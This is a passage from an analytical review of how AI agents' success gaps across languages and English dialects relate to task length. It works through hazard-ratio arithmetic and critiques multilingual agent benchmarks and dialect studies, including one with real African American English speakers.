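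*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which tests models on medical conversations, reports a gap that shrank, though between two models rather than two languages. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o fell from 17.0 points on the first question to 8.8 two turns later, because both models got worse and GPT-5 lost more.

Researchers disagree about why performance drops. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) points to the model's earlier replies and gives examples in which a detail the model invented in one turn led to a wrong final answer. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models can do the tasks but misjudge what the user intends. If they are right, performance in long conversations might drop more for users whose phrasing models interpret less well, which would widen a dialect gap. Their evidence doesn't test this directly.

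*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) extended the experiment to systems that search a collection of documents before answering. It used 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and seven search methods, plus a setting without search. With search, scores fell by 11.7% on average when users revealed their question gradually, and results varied 47% more from run to run.

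Handa and Azad also separated the effect of rewording from that of extra turns. ("Translation" in their title refers to rewording within English.) With a search method that matches words directly, rewording the question as a list of clues lowered the score by 11.7 points on a 100-point scale before any second turn. Spreading the clues over several turns then recovered 5.2 points, because each turn gave the system another chance to find documents it had missed. Rewording lowered scores by only 1.4 to 2.8 points for methods that first used a language model to pick out the names and key terms in the question.

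A dialect changes the wording of a request but not its meaning, so a search tool that matches words may put dialect speakers at a disadvantage at the first step, and later turns may partly make up for it. Longer chains of reasoning did not increase the loss in score. On one family of questions, the average loss was 6.2 points when the answer required two linked facts, 2.1 points with three and 2.4 with four, although starting scores were also lower on the harder questions.

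Both large experiments used only English, which Laban and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested whether models stick to what a long dialogue has established. In English, GPT-5.4 did so in 96% of cases at turn 12 and 82.5% at turn 50. Its pilot with Chinese and Japanese translations found similar failures, but with 30 scenarios and three models, it was too small to show whether the decline is steeper in one language than another.

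### Easy and hard tasks in the same benchmark

The failure rate per step can also appear to fall on longer tasks even when it stays constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance.

| Steps | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed | Apparent hazard since the previous row |
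|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 34.9% | 62.7% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 12.2% | 47.0% | 2.8% |
| 40 | 66.9% | 1.5% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| 80 | 44.8% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 1.1% |

The last column starts from step zero in the first row. It drops by three-quarters because the agent fails most of the hard tasks within the first twenty steps. Almost all the successes on longer tasks come from easy ones, so the apparent hazard approaches the easy tasks' hazard of 1%.

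Mixing tasks also hides part of a language gap. If the other group has twice the hazard on both types of task, its success rate on each type is the square of the reference group's. Its overall success rates are 47% at 10 steps, 34% at 20, 22% at 40 and 10% at 80, which puts it 16, 13, 12 and 12 percentage points behind the reference group. Someone looking at these gaps would conclude that the disadvantage doesn't grow with length, even though it compounds at every step of every task.

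The plot of the logarithm of the ratio is also misleading. It should be a straight line from zero, so its value at 80 steps should be eight times its value at 10. In this example it rises from 0.29 to 0.80, less than a threefold increase. That looks like a large initial disadvantage followed by a small one at each later step. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing the groups on the same tasks and analysing easy and hard tasks separately.

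Error rates vary across users as well as tasks. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps for the reference group and for half of a dialect's speakers, but on 3% for the other half, who use more of the dialect's features. Its average error rate for the dialect's speakers is 2%. On 69-step tasks, it completes 50% for the first half and 12% for the second, or 31% overall. If it erred on 2% of steps for every speaker, it would complete 25%. The uneven error rates therefore reduce the average gap with the reference group from 25 points to 19, but leave half of the dialect's speakers 38 points behind.

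### Whether the hazard falls during a task

The mixing problem is central to the dispute about METR's data. The flexible curve that Hamilton fitted is a Weibull curve, which gives the success rate on a task of length t as

exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the scale and κ determines the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

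With a κ of 0.6, which Ord considers typical of AI agents, an agent that completes half of its tasks at one length would complete about 35% of tasks twice as long, compared with 25% if the hazard were constant. On tasks shorter than its 50% time horizon, it would do worse than the constant-hazard model predicts. But Ord warns that predictions for very easy or very long tasks are uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and the two curves differ by a factor of 20 in the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time.

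Ord had already noted in a footnote to the original half-life paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Zhao allowed for this by looking at how often repeated runs of the same task agree, which shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In the table above, the agent completes 62.7% of ten-step tasks. If those tasks were all equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 39% of the time. With the mixture, both succeed 47% of the time, because runs of an easy task usually succeed together and runs of a hard task usually fail together.

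After allowing for such differences, Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the hazard falls within tasks, though this doesn't prove that it stays constant. For several leading models, the estimates suggested a rising hazard, as one would expect if errors led to more errors. But in the newer of METR's two data releases, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The result also depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's experiments showed that this can be false.

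If the hazard falls during a task and the hazard ratio between two groups stays constant, most of the gap between them opens in the early steps, and a better reading of the opening request could remove much of it. If the hazard rises, the gap grows faster as the task goes on. METR's data can't show which applies to a language gap, because nobody in this debate has compared groups of users.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another reading of METR's data, one that doesn't involve accumulating errors. It treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, doubling the length halves the agent's odds of success. If the agent's time horizon were half as long for one group, that group's success rate would trail by at most 17 percentage points, compared with at most 25 under a constant hazard. The gap would still change with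 task length, but because longer tasks are harder rather than because the agent has had more chances to make mistakes.

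## Measuring the gap across languages, from one tool call to a whole task

Researchers have measured language gaps on single tool calls and on whole tasks. Single-call tests come closest to measuring the per-step gap, and whole-task tests measure the task gap. Neither kind of test shows by itself whether the gap grows with the length of a run, but together they give realistic numbers for the formulas.

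### Single tool calls

In a single-call test, the model reads one request and a list of tools, and must choose the right tool and fill in its arguments. *MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025) runs this kind of test in 52 languages. Its requests come from an older multilingual collection of short commands, while the tool names stay in English.

A tool call can be wrong for at least two reasons. The model may misunderstand the request, or it may fill in a value that the tool doesn't accept. *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes, using 200 tasks in four languages. For example, if someone asks in Hindi for an aisle seat, the model might understand the request but put the Hindi word into a field that accepts only "aisle", so the call fails.

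The two causes should affect a long run differently. A value in the wrong language can spoil any call whose arguments come from the user's words, so the disadvantage recurs and could compound. But the tool will often return an error or an empty result, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself. A misunderstood request harms the run near the start and may produce no error. An agent that scores the same in two languages on single calls could therefore score very differently in them on long tasks.

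*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often agents pass bad arguments to tools in longer conversations, using a language model to look for errors in customer service runs. With everything translated out of English, the model found 0.91 argument errors per 100 agent turns. That is 2.8 times the English rate, but only about 0.6 more errors per 100 turns. Missed actions and broken rules were each about seven times as common as bad arguments, so bad arguments can't explain most of the failures.

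It wouldn't be a fair test of compounding to raise the success rates from a single-call test to the power of n and compare the resulting gap with a whole-task benchmark. The two kinds of benchmark use different models, requests and scoring rules, and a single-call test leaves out most of what an agent does, such as deciding when to ask a question and when to stop.

### A simulated phone in eleven languages

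Caciolai and colleagues built their benchmark from GAIA2, in which an agent works on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps full of an invented person's data. They used 640 tasks of four kinds: searching for information, carrying out instructions, adapting to changes and handling ambiguous requests. They had Google's Gemma model translate the requests and the phone's contents into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Hindi, Mandarin, Japanese, Turkish and Indonesian. The agent therefore encounters the other language throughout the run, not only in the opening request.

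Each agent tried each task three times. These are the shares of tasks that it solved at least once (pass@3):

| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
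| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Every agent did worse on average outside English, but the size of the drop varied widely by language. Claude scored about 3 points lower in Spanish than in English and about 13 points lower in Japanese. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B solved half as many tasks in Hindi as in English. Mandarin was among the three hardest languages for most agents even though it has plenty of training text, so the amount of text available for a language doesn't fully explain these gaps.

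The gap also varied with the kind of task. Claude's was 2.6 points on tasks that required adapting to changes and 12.6 on search tasks. A single figure for "the language gap" therefore depends on which languages and tasks are averaged.

Section-wide averages also show only the net gap, after gains on some tasks have offset some of the losses on others. Caciolai's team paired Claude's English runs of each task with its runs in each other language, which gave 6,056 pairs. Claude passed every English run in 3,615 of them. In the other language, it passed every run in 61% of those 3,615 pairs, some runs in 27% and none in 12%. In another 49 pairs, it failed every English run but passed every run in the other language.

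More reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team tested Claude in Italian, Japanese and Turkish at two of its highest reasoning settings. The gap averaged 9.2 points at the lower setting and 7.8 at the higher one. On tasks that involved carrying out instructions in Japanese, it was still almost 19 points.

The gap also depends on how success is measured. Claude's gap was 9.1 points when one success in three runs was enough (pass@3), 14.0 points on a single run, and 17.5 points when all three runs had to succeed. So Claude can solve many of these tasks in the other languages, but less reliably. A benchmark that reports only pass@3 understates the gap for someone who gets one attempt.

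The researchers attributed 55% of Claude's gap to the agent itself and the rest to translation defects and grading errors.

### Applying the hazard ratio to 23 languages

*BabelArena* covers more languages, including some with little training text. It takes 699 tasks from four existing families of benchmarks, which involve booking and ordering services, long planning problems, customer service and office work. It translates the requests, instructions, tool descriptions and most of the surrounding data into 22 languages.

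They then sorted the languages into three groups. The high-resource group is English, Chinese, Japanese, French, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. The low-resource group is Belarusian, Eastern Punjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Burmese, Lao, Tamil and Telugu. The middle group has eight languages, including Thai and Turkish. Five models attempted every task three times in every language, and all five did worst in the low-resource group.

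Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 51.3% of single runs in the high-resource group, 48.1% in the middle group and 44.8% in the low-resource group. If each group has its own risk of failure and the ratio between the risks stays constant through a task, the hazard ratio between the top and bottom groups is

k = ln(0.448) / ln(0.513) ≈ 1.20

The formula for the largest possible gap gives about 6.8 points for this ratio (6.7 if k is rounded to 1.2). The observed gap is 6.5 points, so it is already close to its maximum. The other models show the same thing:

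| Model | High-resource group | Low-resource group | Gap in points | Hazard ratio | Largest gap for that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 44.8% | 6.5 | 1.20 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2% | 44.7% | 6.5 | 1.20 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 36.4% | 9.5 | 1.30 | 9.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8% | 40.1% | 5.7 | 1.17 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 36.8% | 8.5 | 1.26 | 8.6 |

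This is less of a coincidence than it looks, because for ratios this small the gap peaks where the reference group completes about 40% of its tasks, and all five models score fairly close to that. The peak is also broad. With Claude's ratio, the gap stays above 6 points whenever the reference group completes between 25% and 58% of its tasks. A researcher could therefore compare tasks of quite different lengths, with completion rates in that range, and see almost no change in the gap, even though the disadvantage compounds at every step.

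The same ratio would produce a much smaller gap on easier tasks. If the high-resource group completed 90% of short tasks, the low-resource group would complete about 88%. A company might well dismiss that two-point gap, even though it would reflect the same ratio as the 6.5-point gap observed here.

The calculation assumes that the ratio stays constant during a run, which a test of growth would have to check. If later steps are more unequal than earlier ones, longer tasks could push the gap above 6.8 points. The calculation also assumes that the difference comes from the agent, although translations into the low-resource languages received somewhat lower quality scores. The high-resource group includes English, so if agents do better in English than in the group's other six languages, the gap between English and the low-resource group is larger than the one in the table.

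The formula for k also treats all tasks as equally hard, but they aren't. If they were, Claude would succeed three times in a row on 13.5% of tasks in the high-resource group (0.513 cubed). It did so on 34.3%, because it solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The language gap on both kinds is necessarily small, so the pooled rates understate the ratio on the tasks in between.

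To estimate by how much, we can fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates of individual tasks. The curve that matches both of Claude's figures for the high-resource group implies a hazard ratio of about 1.5 instead of 1.2, a substantially larger disadvantage per step. The conclusion about the peak still holds, because with this mix of tasks the gap would peak at only about 7 points, on tasks roughly half as long as the ones tested.

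We can also express the disadvantage as a delay, using METR's current doubling time for software tasks. A ratio of 1.2 puts the low-resource group about one month behind, and 1.5 puts it about two months behind. As before, this assumes that a trend from software work applies here.

The result is different on the phone benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 71% of single runs in English and 57% in the other languages. This implies a hazard ratio of about 1.6. At that ratio, the largest possible gap is about 18 points, and the observed gap is 14. The English success rate is well above the level at which the gap peaks, so tasks about twice as long could widen the gap even if the ratio stayed the same. If we count only the 55% of the gap that Caciolai's team attributed to the agent, the ratio falls to about 1.3.

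Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, had already reached the largest gap possible at its ratio of 1.2. On the phone benchmark, it succeeded in about 43% of single runs in English and had a gap of 7.7 points, about half the size of Claude's. Gemini's gap could not grow on longer tasks unless the ratio rose.

The same arithmetic applies to requiring three successes in a row, which multiplies the hazard by three, just as tripling the length of the task would. On the phone benchmark, where Claude usually succeeds, this requirement widened its gap from 14.0 to 17.5 points. In BabelArena, where success rates were lower, it narrowed Claude's gap from 6.5 to 4.7 points and also narrowed the gaps of the other four models. These figures concern repeated runs, so they don't show errors building up within a run, but they do show that real gaps can widen or narrow when the requirement gets stricter.

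### How much of the task is in the other language

Nguyen and colleagues asked which part of a task causes the trouble. They adapted τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark, to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. The 278 tasks involve a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Three agents attempted each task three times in four settings:

| Setting | What is in the other language | Mean success on single runs |
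|---|---|---|
| English baseline | Nothing | 0.62 |
| Interaction | The conversation between user and agent | 0.61 |
| Tools | The descriptions of the tools | 0.55 |
| Full domain | Conversation, tools, company rules and database | 0.51 |

The settings don't build on one another in order, because the tools setting goes back to an English conversation. Its average also covers only two agents, while the others cover three. The apparent steady decline in the numbers may therefore not reflect only how much of the task has moved out of English.

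That second difference may account for the whole drop from 0.61 to 0.55. Kimi K2.5 was the best agent in English, with a mean of 0.75, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.66 and Qwen3-235B scored 0.45. The last two average about 0.55 in English, so if Kimi is the missing agent, translating the tool descriptions barely lowered the average. Nguyen and colleagues' separate results for Kimi with translated tools support this reading. Averaged over the five languages, it completed 73% of airline tasks (71% in English), 64% of shop tasks (56% in English) and 96% of telecom tasks (almost 100% in English).

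The drop to 0.51 in the full domain is more convincing because all three agents contribute to it. It corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 1.4, compared with about 1.03 for the one-point drop in the interaction setting. Thai had the lowest average in the full domain, at 0.45, and Mandarin the highest, at 0.58. Kimi's average fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

The interaction setting is the closest to a dialect speaker's situation, since only the language of the conversation changes. The average loss there was one point, which suggests that agents can cope well with this change, but one agent lost much more in one domain. Qwen3-235B completed 36% of telecom tasks in English, but an average of 24% when the conversation was in another language and only 16% when it was in Filipino. An agent may also misread a dialect in ways it would not misread Thai.

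*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated only the user's side of the task and left the web pages, code and documents that the agents consulted unchanged. The researchers considered this realistic because many companies serve users in several languages through systems that run in English. The benchmark contains 805 tasks in English and eleven other languages, drawn from four English benchmarks: GAIA (general assistance), SWE-bench (fixing software bugs), a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and a security test.

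Both performance and security got worse outside English. The size of the decline varied by task and correlated with the share of the input that was not in English. For example, a bug report may contain code that is the same in every translation, while an everyday question may be translated in full.

This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of language, because Hofman and colleagues used different agents and models for the four benchmarks, which also differ in difficulty. Within each benchmark, they kept the agent, model and tools fixed, so the comparison between languages is much less confounded than the comparison between kinds of task.

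If the proportion of translated input does matter, longer runs could have opposite effects in different systems. Suppose an agent reads one request in Hindi and then twenty pages in English. Each page makes Hindi a smaller part of what it has read, and most of its later decisions may be the same as they would be for an English speaker. In a fully translated system, every new page is another chance to misread something. The gap would therefore tend to stay flat in the first system and compound in the second. Neither MAPS nor SEATauBench tested this by varying task length while holding the proportion of translated text constant.

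### Larger models and four ways to measure the gap

Caciolai and colleagues also tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5, a family of models from Alibaba, on the phone benchmark. They found that the gap does not close as models get larger. It widened from 8.1 points for the lowest-scoring model to 12.7 for the highest-scoring one, which is also the largest. But whether better models are more unequal depends on the scale:

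| Model | English | Other languages | Gap in points | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of odds | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B | 17.8% | 9.7% | 8.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 122B-A10B | 19.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| 27B | 27.5% | 17.1% | 10.4 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.37 |
| 397B-A17B | 31.6% | 18.8% | 12.7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.45 |

The success rates are for single runs. The number before the first "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the number after "A", if there is one, is how many billion it uses at a time. The rows follow the researchers' order, from lowest average score to highest, so the 27B model comes third despite having the fewest total parameters. The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate.

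From the first row to the last, the gap in points grows by more than half, but success in the other languages rises from 55% of the English rate to 60%, which suggests less inequality. The odds ratio is the same in both rows. The hazard ratio rises, which suggests that the highest-scoring model is somewhat more unequal than the lowest-scoring one.

The lowest-scoring model fails most tasks in every language, so its gap in points can't be very large. As models improve from there, the gap tends to widen even if the hazard ratio stays the same. At that model's ratio of 1.35, an English success rate of 31.6% would mean a gap of about 10.5 points. The widening from 8.1 to 10.5 points therefore doesn't require an increase in inequality, but the remaining two points or so do.

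The middle rows don't fit a steady trend from the first row to the last. Success in the other languages is 55%, 62%, 62% and 60% of the English rate, so nearly all the improvement occurs between the first two models, followed by a slight decline. The hazard ratio falls before it rises. Four models from one family, one of them with a different architecture, can't establish how the gap changes with model size in general.

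Comparing short and long tasks raises the same problem, because longer tasks, like weaker models, lower the success rate in every language. Reporting both success rates, not only the gap, lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

### Gaps by number of steps

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the data needed here because it reports success by both language and length. The benchmark has 1,600 office-type tasks in seven languages, with separate sets for the United States and the United Kingdom. For example, an agent might have to update a spreadsheet and write an email. A run succeeds only if the result is right and unrelated files are unchanged.

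The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on about 58% of English tasks and 46% of those in other languages. It did worst in Chinese, at 38.6%. But the Chinese tasks may have been harder, because the researchers wrote separate tasks for each language, instead of translating one set, so that names, documents and customs would fit the setting.

Part of the gap seems to come from how well each model handles each language. If the tasks alone caused it, it should be similar for every agent, but Qwen-3-32B scored lower than Gemini overall and higher in Chinese, with 43.5%. A smaller Qwen model scored the same in Chinese as in American English.

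The benchmark also groups tasks by the number of steps in a reference solution:

| Steps in the reference solution | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.6% | 59.5% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 52.1% | 51.5% | 25.8% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 43.5% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 35.5% | 15.8% |

Success rates fall by the same number of points with each extra step: 8.5 for Gemini, 8.0 for GPT-5 and 5.0 for Llama. The other six agents' declines are also constant to within a tenth of a point. With a few hundred tasks at each length, chance alone would normally move the figures by a couple of points, so they look more like smoothed values than raw success rates. That makes them a weak basis for estimating how errors accumulate.

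More importantly, Ranaldi and colleagues break down their main results by language and by task length, but not by both together, so one can't see whether the gap between languages is larger on five-step tasks than on two-step tasks.

Even the full breakdown would probably not settle the question. If the hazard ratio between English and the other languages is the same at every length, it has to be about 1.4 to match Gemini's overall figures, and the gap would grow from roughly 10 points on two-step tasks to 12 on five-step tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly over settings and lengths, there are about 100 English tasks and 300 in other languages at each length, which gives each gap a standard error of five to six points. The range from two to five steps is too narrow, and the benchmark too small, to detect a two-point change.

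The other whole-task results described here don't break down the language gap by number of steps either. Caciolai and colleagues report results by language, agent and kind of task, but not by length. *BabelArena* includes a set of long planning problems, but it combines all languages when it compares benchmark families and all benchmark families when it compares language groups, so readers can't check whether the gap is wider on the planning problems than elsewhere. The main comparison in MAPS is by the proportion of input that was translated, not by task length.

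*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was designed for long tasks in ten languages. BabelArena's comparison of benchmarks lists it as having 67 tasks and 67 task versions in total, one for each task, so nobody can compare the same task in two languages.

The closest to direct evidence is a set of 16 cases that Nguyen and colleagues inspected by hand. In each case, agents solved the task in at least one of nine English runs but in none of nine runs in another language. The agents had typically left a sequence of actions unfinished, such as topping up a customer's data or changing settings on a phone. The researchers concluded that the main problem was "compounded execution difficulty", though they could not rule out translation errors.

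This fits the idea that gaps grow over long sequences, but it is a weak test because the researchers selected tasks that had failed in the other language and did not check whether tasks with fewer actions had smaller gaps. The 16 cases also seem to come only from the telecom tasks, where their number equals the difference between the English and translated totals. In the shop tasks, Indonesian alone had about 15 fewer solvable tasks than English. If the shop tasks take fewer actions, this gap would be evidence against long sequences being the main cause.

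## Measuring the gap for dialect speakers

Agents lost only one point on average when Nguyen and colleagues translated just the conversation, but studies of dialects have found gaps from almost nothing to 19 points. Much of that range comes from how researchers obtained the dialect text, and only one of the agent studies below used real speakers.

### Single answers

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, a benchmark of 1,216 questions in programming, mathematics, logic and planning that 13 hired speakers of African American English rewrote in their dialect. Average accuracy across the models of the time fell from 59.7% on the original questions to 52.9% on the rewritten ones. GPT-4o dropped from 83.2% to 71.6%, though asking it to reason step by step cut its gap from 11.6 points to 4.3. OpenAI's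 o1, which reasons before it answers, lost 2.6 points.

Planning questions, which combine several kinds of reasoning, had the largest relative drop in accuracy, 30% (from 30.2% to 21.2%). Lin and colleagues suggest that such composite tasks may be more sensitive to dialect. But these questions were also the hardest in standard English, and a constant disadvantage removes a larger share of successes on harder tasks. If we treat each question as a short run, the disadvantage was about the same for all four kinds of question, with a hazard ratio of about 1.3 for planning and between 1.2 and 1.3 for the other three.

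Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used a program called Multi-VALUE instead of human writers to put questions into dialect. The program applies a dialect's documented grammar rules to standard sentences, turning "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". GPT-4o-mini lost 0.7 to 2.3 points on three sets of questions in African American English, and 1.6 to 3.1 points in Singaporean English.

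The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a drop of up to 20%. It counts only the questions a model had already answered correctly in standard English, which exaggerates the loss for weak models. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, scored 34.1% on a set of exam questions in both standard and Singaporean English, yet it lost 21.6 points by this measure. A model that often guesses will lose some lucky answers and gain others whenever the wording changes, but the measure leaves out the gains.

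Pan and colleagues traced much of the loss to three features: "it" used for "there" (as in "it's a store on the corner"), a missing "is" before a noun, and "y'all". In the American dialects, each feature alone accounted for 64% to 85% of the loss on the questions where it could occur. If agents behave similarly, the harm to a customer may depend on whether a message contains one of a few constructions.

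In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote the questions in African American English, and the losses were larger. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% on social science questions, but only from 63.8% to 62.0% on logic puzzles. Some of the loss may come from the rewriting, since Zhou and colleagues measured 93.7% agreement in meaning with the originals when they converted questions back to standard English.

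Dialect gaps also appear in Vietnamese. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, had people rewrite 400 items in six groups of Vietnamese dialects. Ten models scored an average of 2.8 points lower on the rewrites than on the originals. The loss was 6.2 points for the dialects of Quang Binh, Quang Tri and Thua Thien Hue in central Vietnam, while scores rose slightly for the northern dialects, which are closest to the written standard. GPT-4o lost no more than about two points in any group. Reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites failed to preserve the meaning and another 21.4% preserved it only partly, so even human rewriting doesn't guarantee that the two versions are equivalent.

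The newest proprietary models in the three later studies, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024. For capable models, the evidence on single answers suggests that the gap is usually a few points, but larger on some subjects.

### Real customers

Seshadri and colleagues had real speakers attempt shop tasks from τ-bench by typing to a GPT-4o agent. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and gave each participant four. They based the levels on how many of five runs GPT-4o completed when a language model played the customer.

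The participants in the United States were White people who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English. The researchers recruited about 40 people for each combination of dialect and age group, except for the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers, which had 22.

| Age | Standard American English | African American English | Gap in points |
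|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |

The overall difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. When they describe the disparity as "compounding", they mean with age, not with the number of steps in a task.

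Whether the gap grows with age is also uncertain. It was significant in each of the two older groups, but that doesn't show that it differs between age groups. The gap was 10.5 points larger among the oldest participants than among the youngest, but a rough calculation that treats all runs as independent gives this difference a standard error of about 8.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

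Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates of 46.2%, 43.5% and 43.7%. The differences between countries were not significant, but with about 160 runs per group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of five points.

The agent took a required action with the wrong details, such as the wrong replacement item, in 39.0% of tasks with African American English speakers and 25.2% of tasks with Standard American English speakers. It also left out required actions somewhat more often with African American English speakers (23.0% against 18.5%). Its rates of unnecessary actions and wrong information were similar for the two groups.

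These figures could reflect an agent that misreads what customers want or customers who ask for the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and attributed 62% of the failures to the user, 24% to the agent and 11% to both. They don't report these shares by dialect. Participants worked from instructions in standard English, and some of the gap could come from how they followed those instructions.

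It is also unclear how much dialect participants used with the agent. They reported their own dialect, and the researchers compared their messages' length, politeness and number of questions, but not grammar. The two groups differed in race and associated factors, so the study measures a gap between the groups more directly than an effect of dialect.

The study can't show whether the gap grows over a run, because it doesn't report results by number of steps. Conversations averaged about 7.4 tool calls for both groups. The success rates are consistent with an agent that gets 88.2% of its tool calls right for African American English speakers and 91.2% for the other group. They are equally consistent with an agent that treats both groups alike, except that an early misunderstanding makes 22% of the African American English speakers' otherwise successful runs fail.

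At the overall hazard ratio of about 1.37, the gap in success rates can be at most 11.5 points. The observed gap is already 11.2 points, so longer tasks could widen it by only 0.3 points unless the ratio rose. The success rates are probably out of date, since they come from GPT-4o, which is far behind current agents.

### Simulated customers

τ-bench normally uses a simulated user, and Seshadri and colleagues checked how well its results predicted those with people. For each of the six difficulty levels, they took the difference between the agent's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with humans, ignoring the sign. They then averaged the differences, weighted by the number of human attempts at each level. This *calibration error* would be zero if simulated users predicted the results perfectly. It was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African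 American English speakers.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They picked equal numbers at each level of success with simulated users, from 0% to 100%, so the agent's average success with those users was 50%. That is within a point of its success with Standard American English speakers (50.6%) but almost 11 points above its success with African American English speakers (39.4%). A company that relied on the simulation would have overestimated the agent's success with African American English speakers.

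Some of the calibration error is chance variation. Participants in the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, those that GPT-4o failed in all five runs with a simulated user. More runs with a simulated user would probably have produced some successes too, since GPT-4o may fail a task five times and still succeed on the sixth attempt.

Simulated users were polite in 39% of their messages, about twice as often as people. Telling the simulated users to be polite only occasionally greatly reduced the difference in calibration error between the groups. The error fell by 4.9 points for African American English speakers, to about 15, and rose by 2.4 points for Standard American English speakers, to about 14. Politeness doesn't explain the original difference in success, because the two groups of people were about equally polite.

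The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. With the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 shop tasks, success was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. That difference is almost as large as the dialect gap. Giving simulated users a name and city from a particular country didn't reliably reduce calibration error. The error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants, and the simulated users' messages showed no obvious regional features.

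### Rule-generated dialects in office tasks

Researchers can use a rewriting program to test newer agents on the same request in several varieties of English. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used Multi-VALUE to rewrite requests in Indian, Singaporean, Black South African and Nigerian English. They kept only the rewrites that a language model judged to be requests for the same thing as the original.

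The tests used three benchmarks. EnronQA has 400 questions about emails in a person's archive. The 90 office tasks from WorkBench each have a single instruction that the agent could complete with email tools. ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which a user makes requests over several turns. The table gives GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate on the original requests and the change in points for each variety. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a change at least this large if the variety had no effect.

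| | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9 (0.001) | −14.7 (0.004) | −1.9 (0.51) |
| Singaporean English | −2.6 (0.02) | −8.7 (0.03) | −7.0 (0.047) |
| Black South African English | −2.7 (0.02) | 0.0 (1.00) | −0.7 (0.81) |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 (0.03) | −6.8 (0.06) | −0.4 (0.87) |

Seven of the twelve changes are significant at the 5% level, but Chen and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. With a strict adjustment, only the two large effects of Indian English would remain significant, and the one on ToolTalk would be borderline. The ToolTalk effect also has a wide 95% confidence interval, a loss of between 4.7 and 25.3 points.

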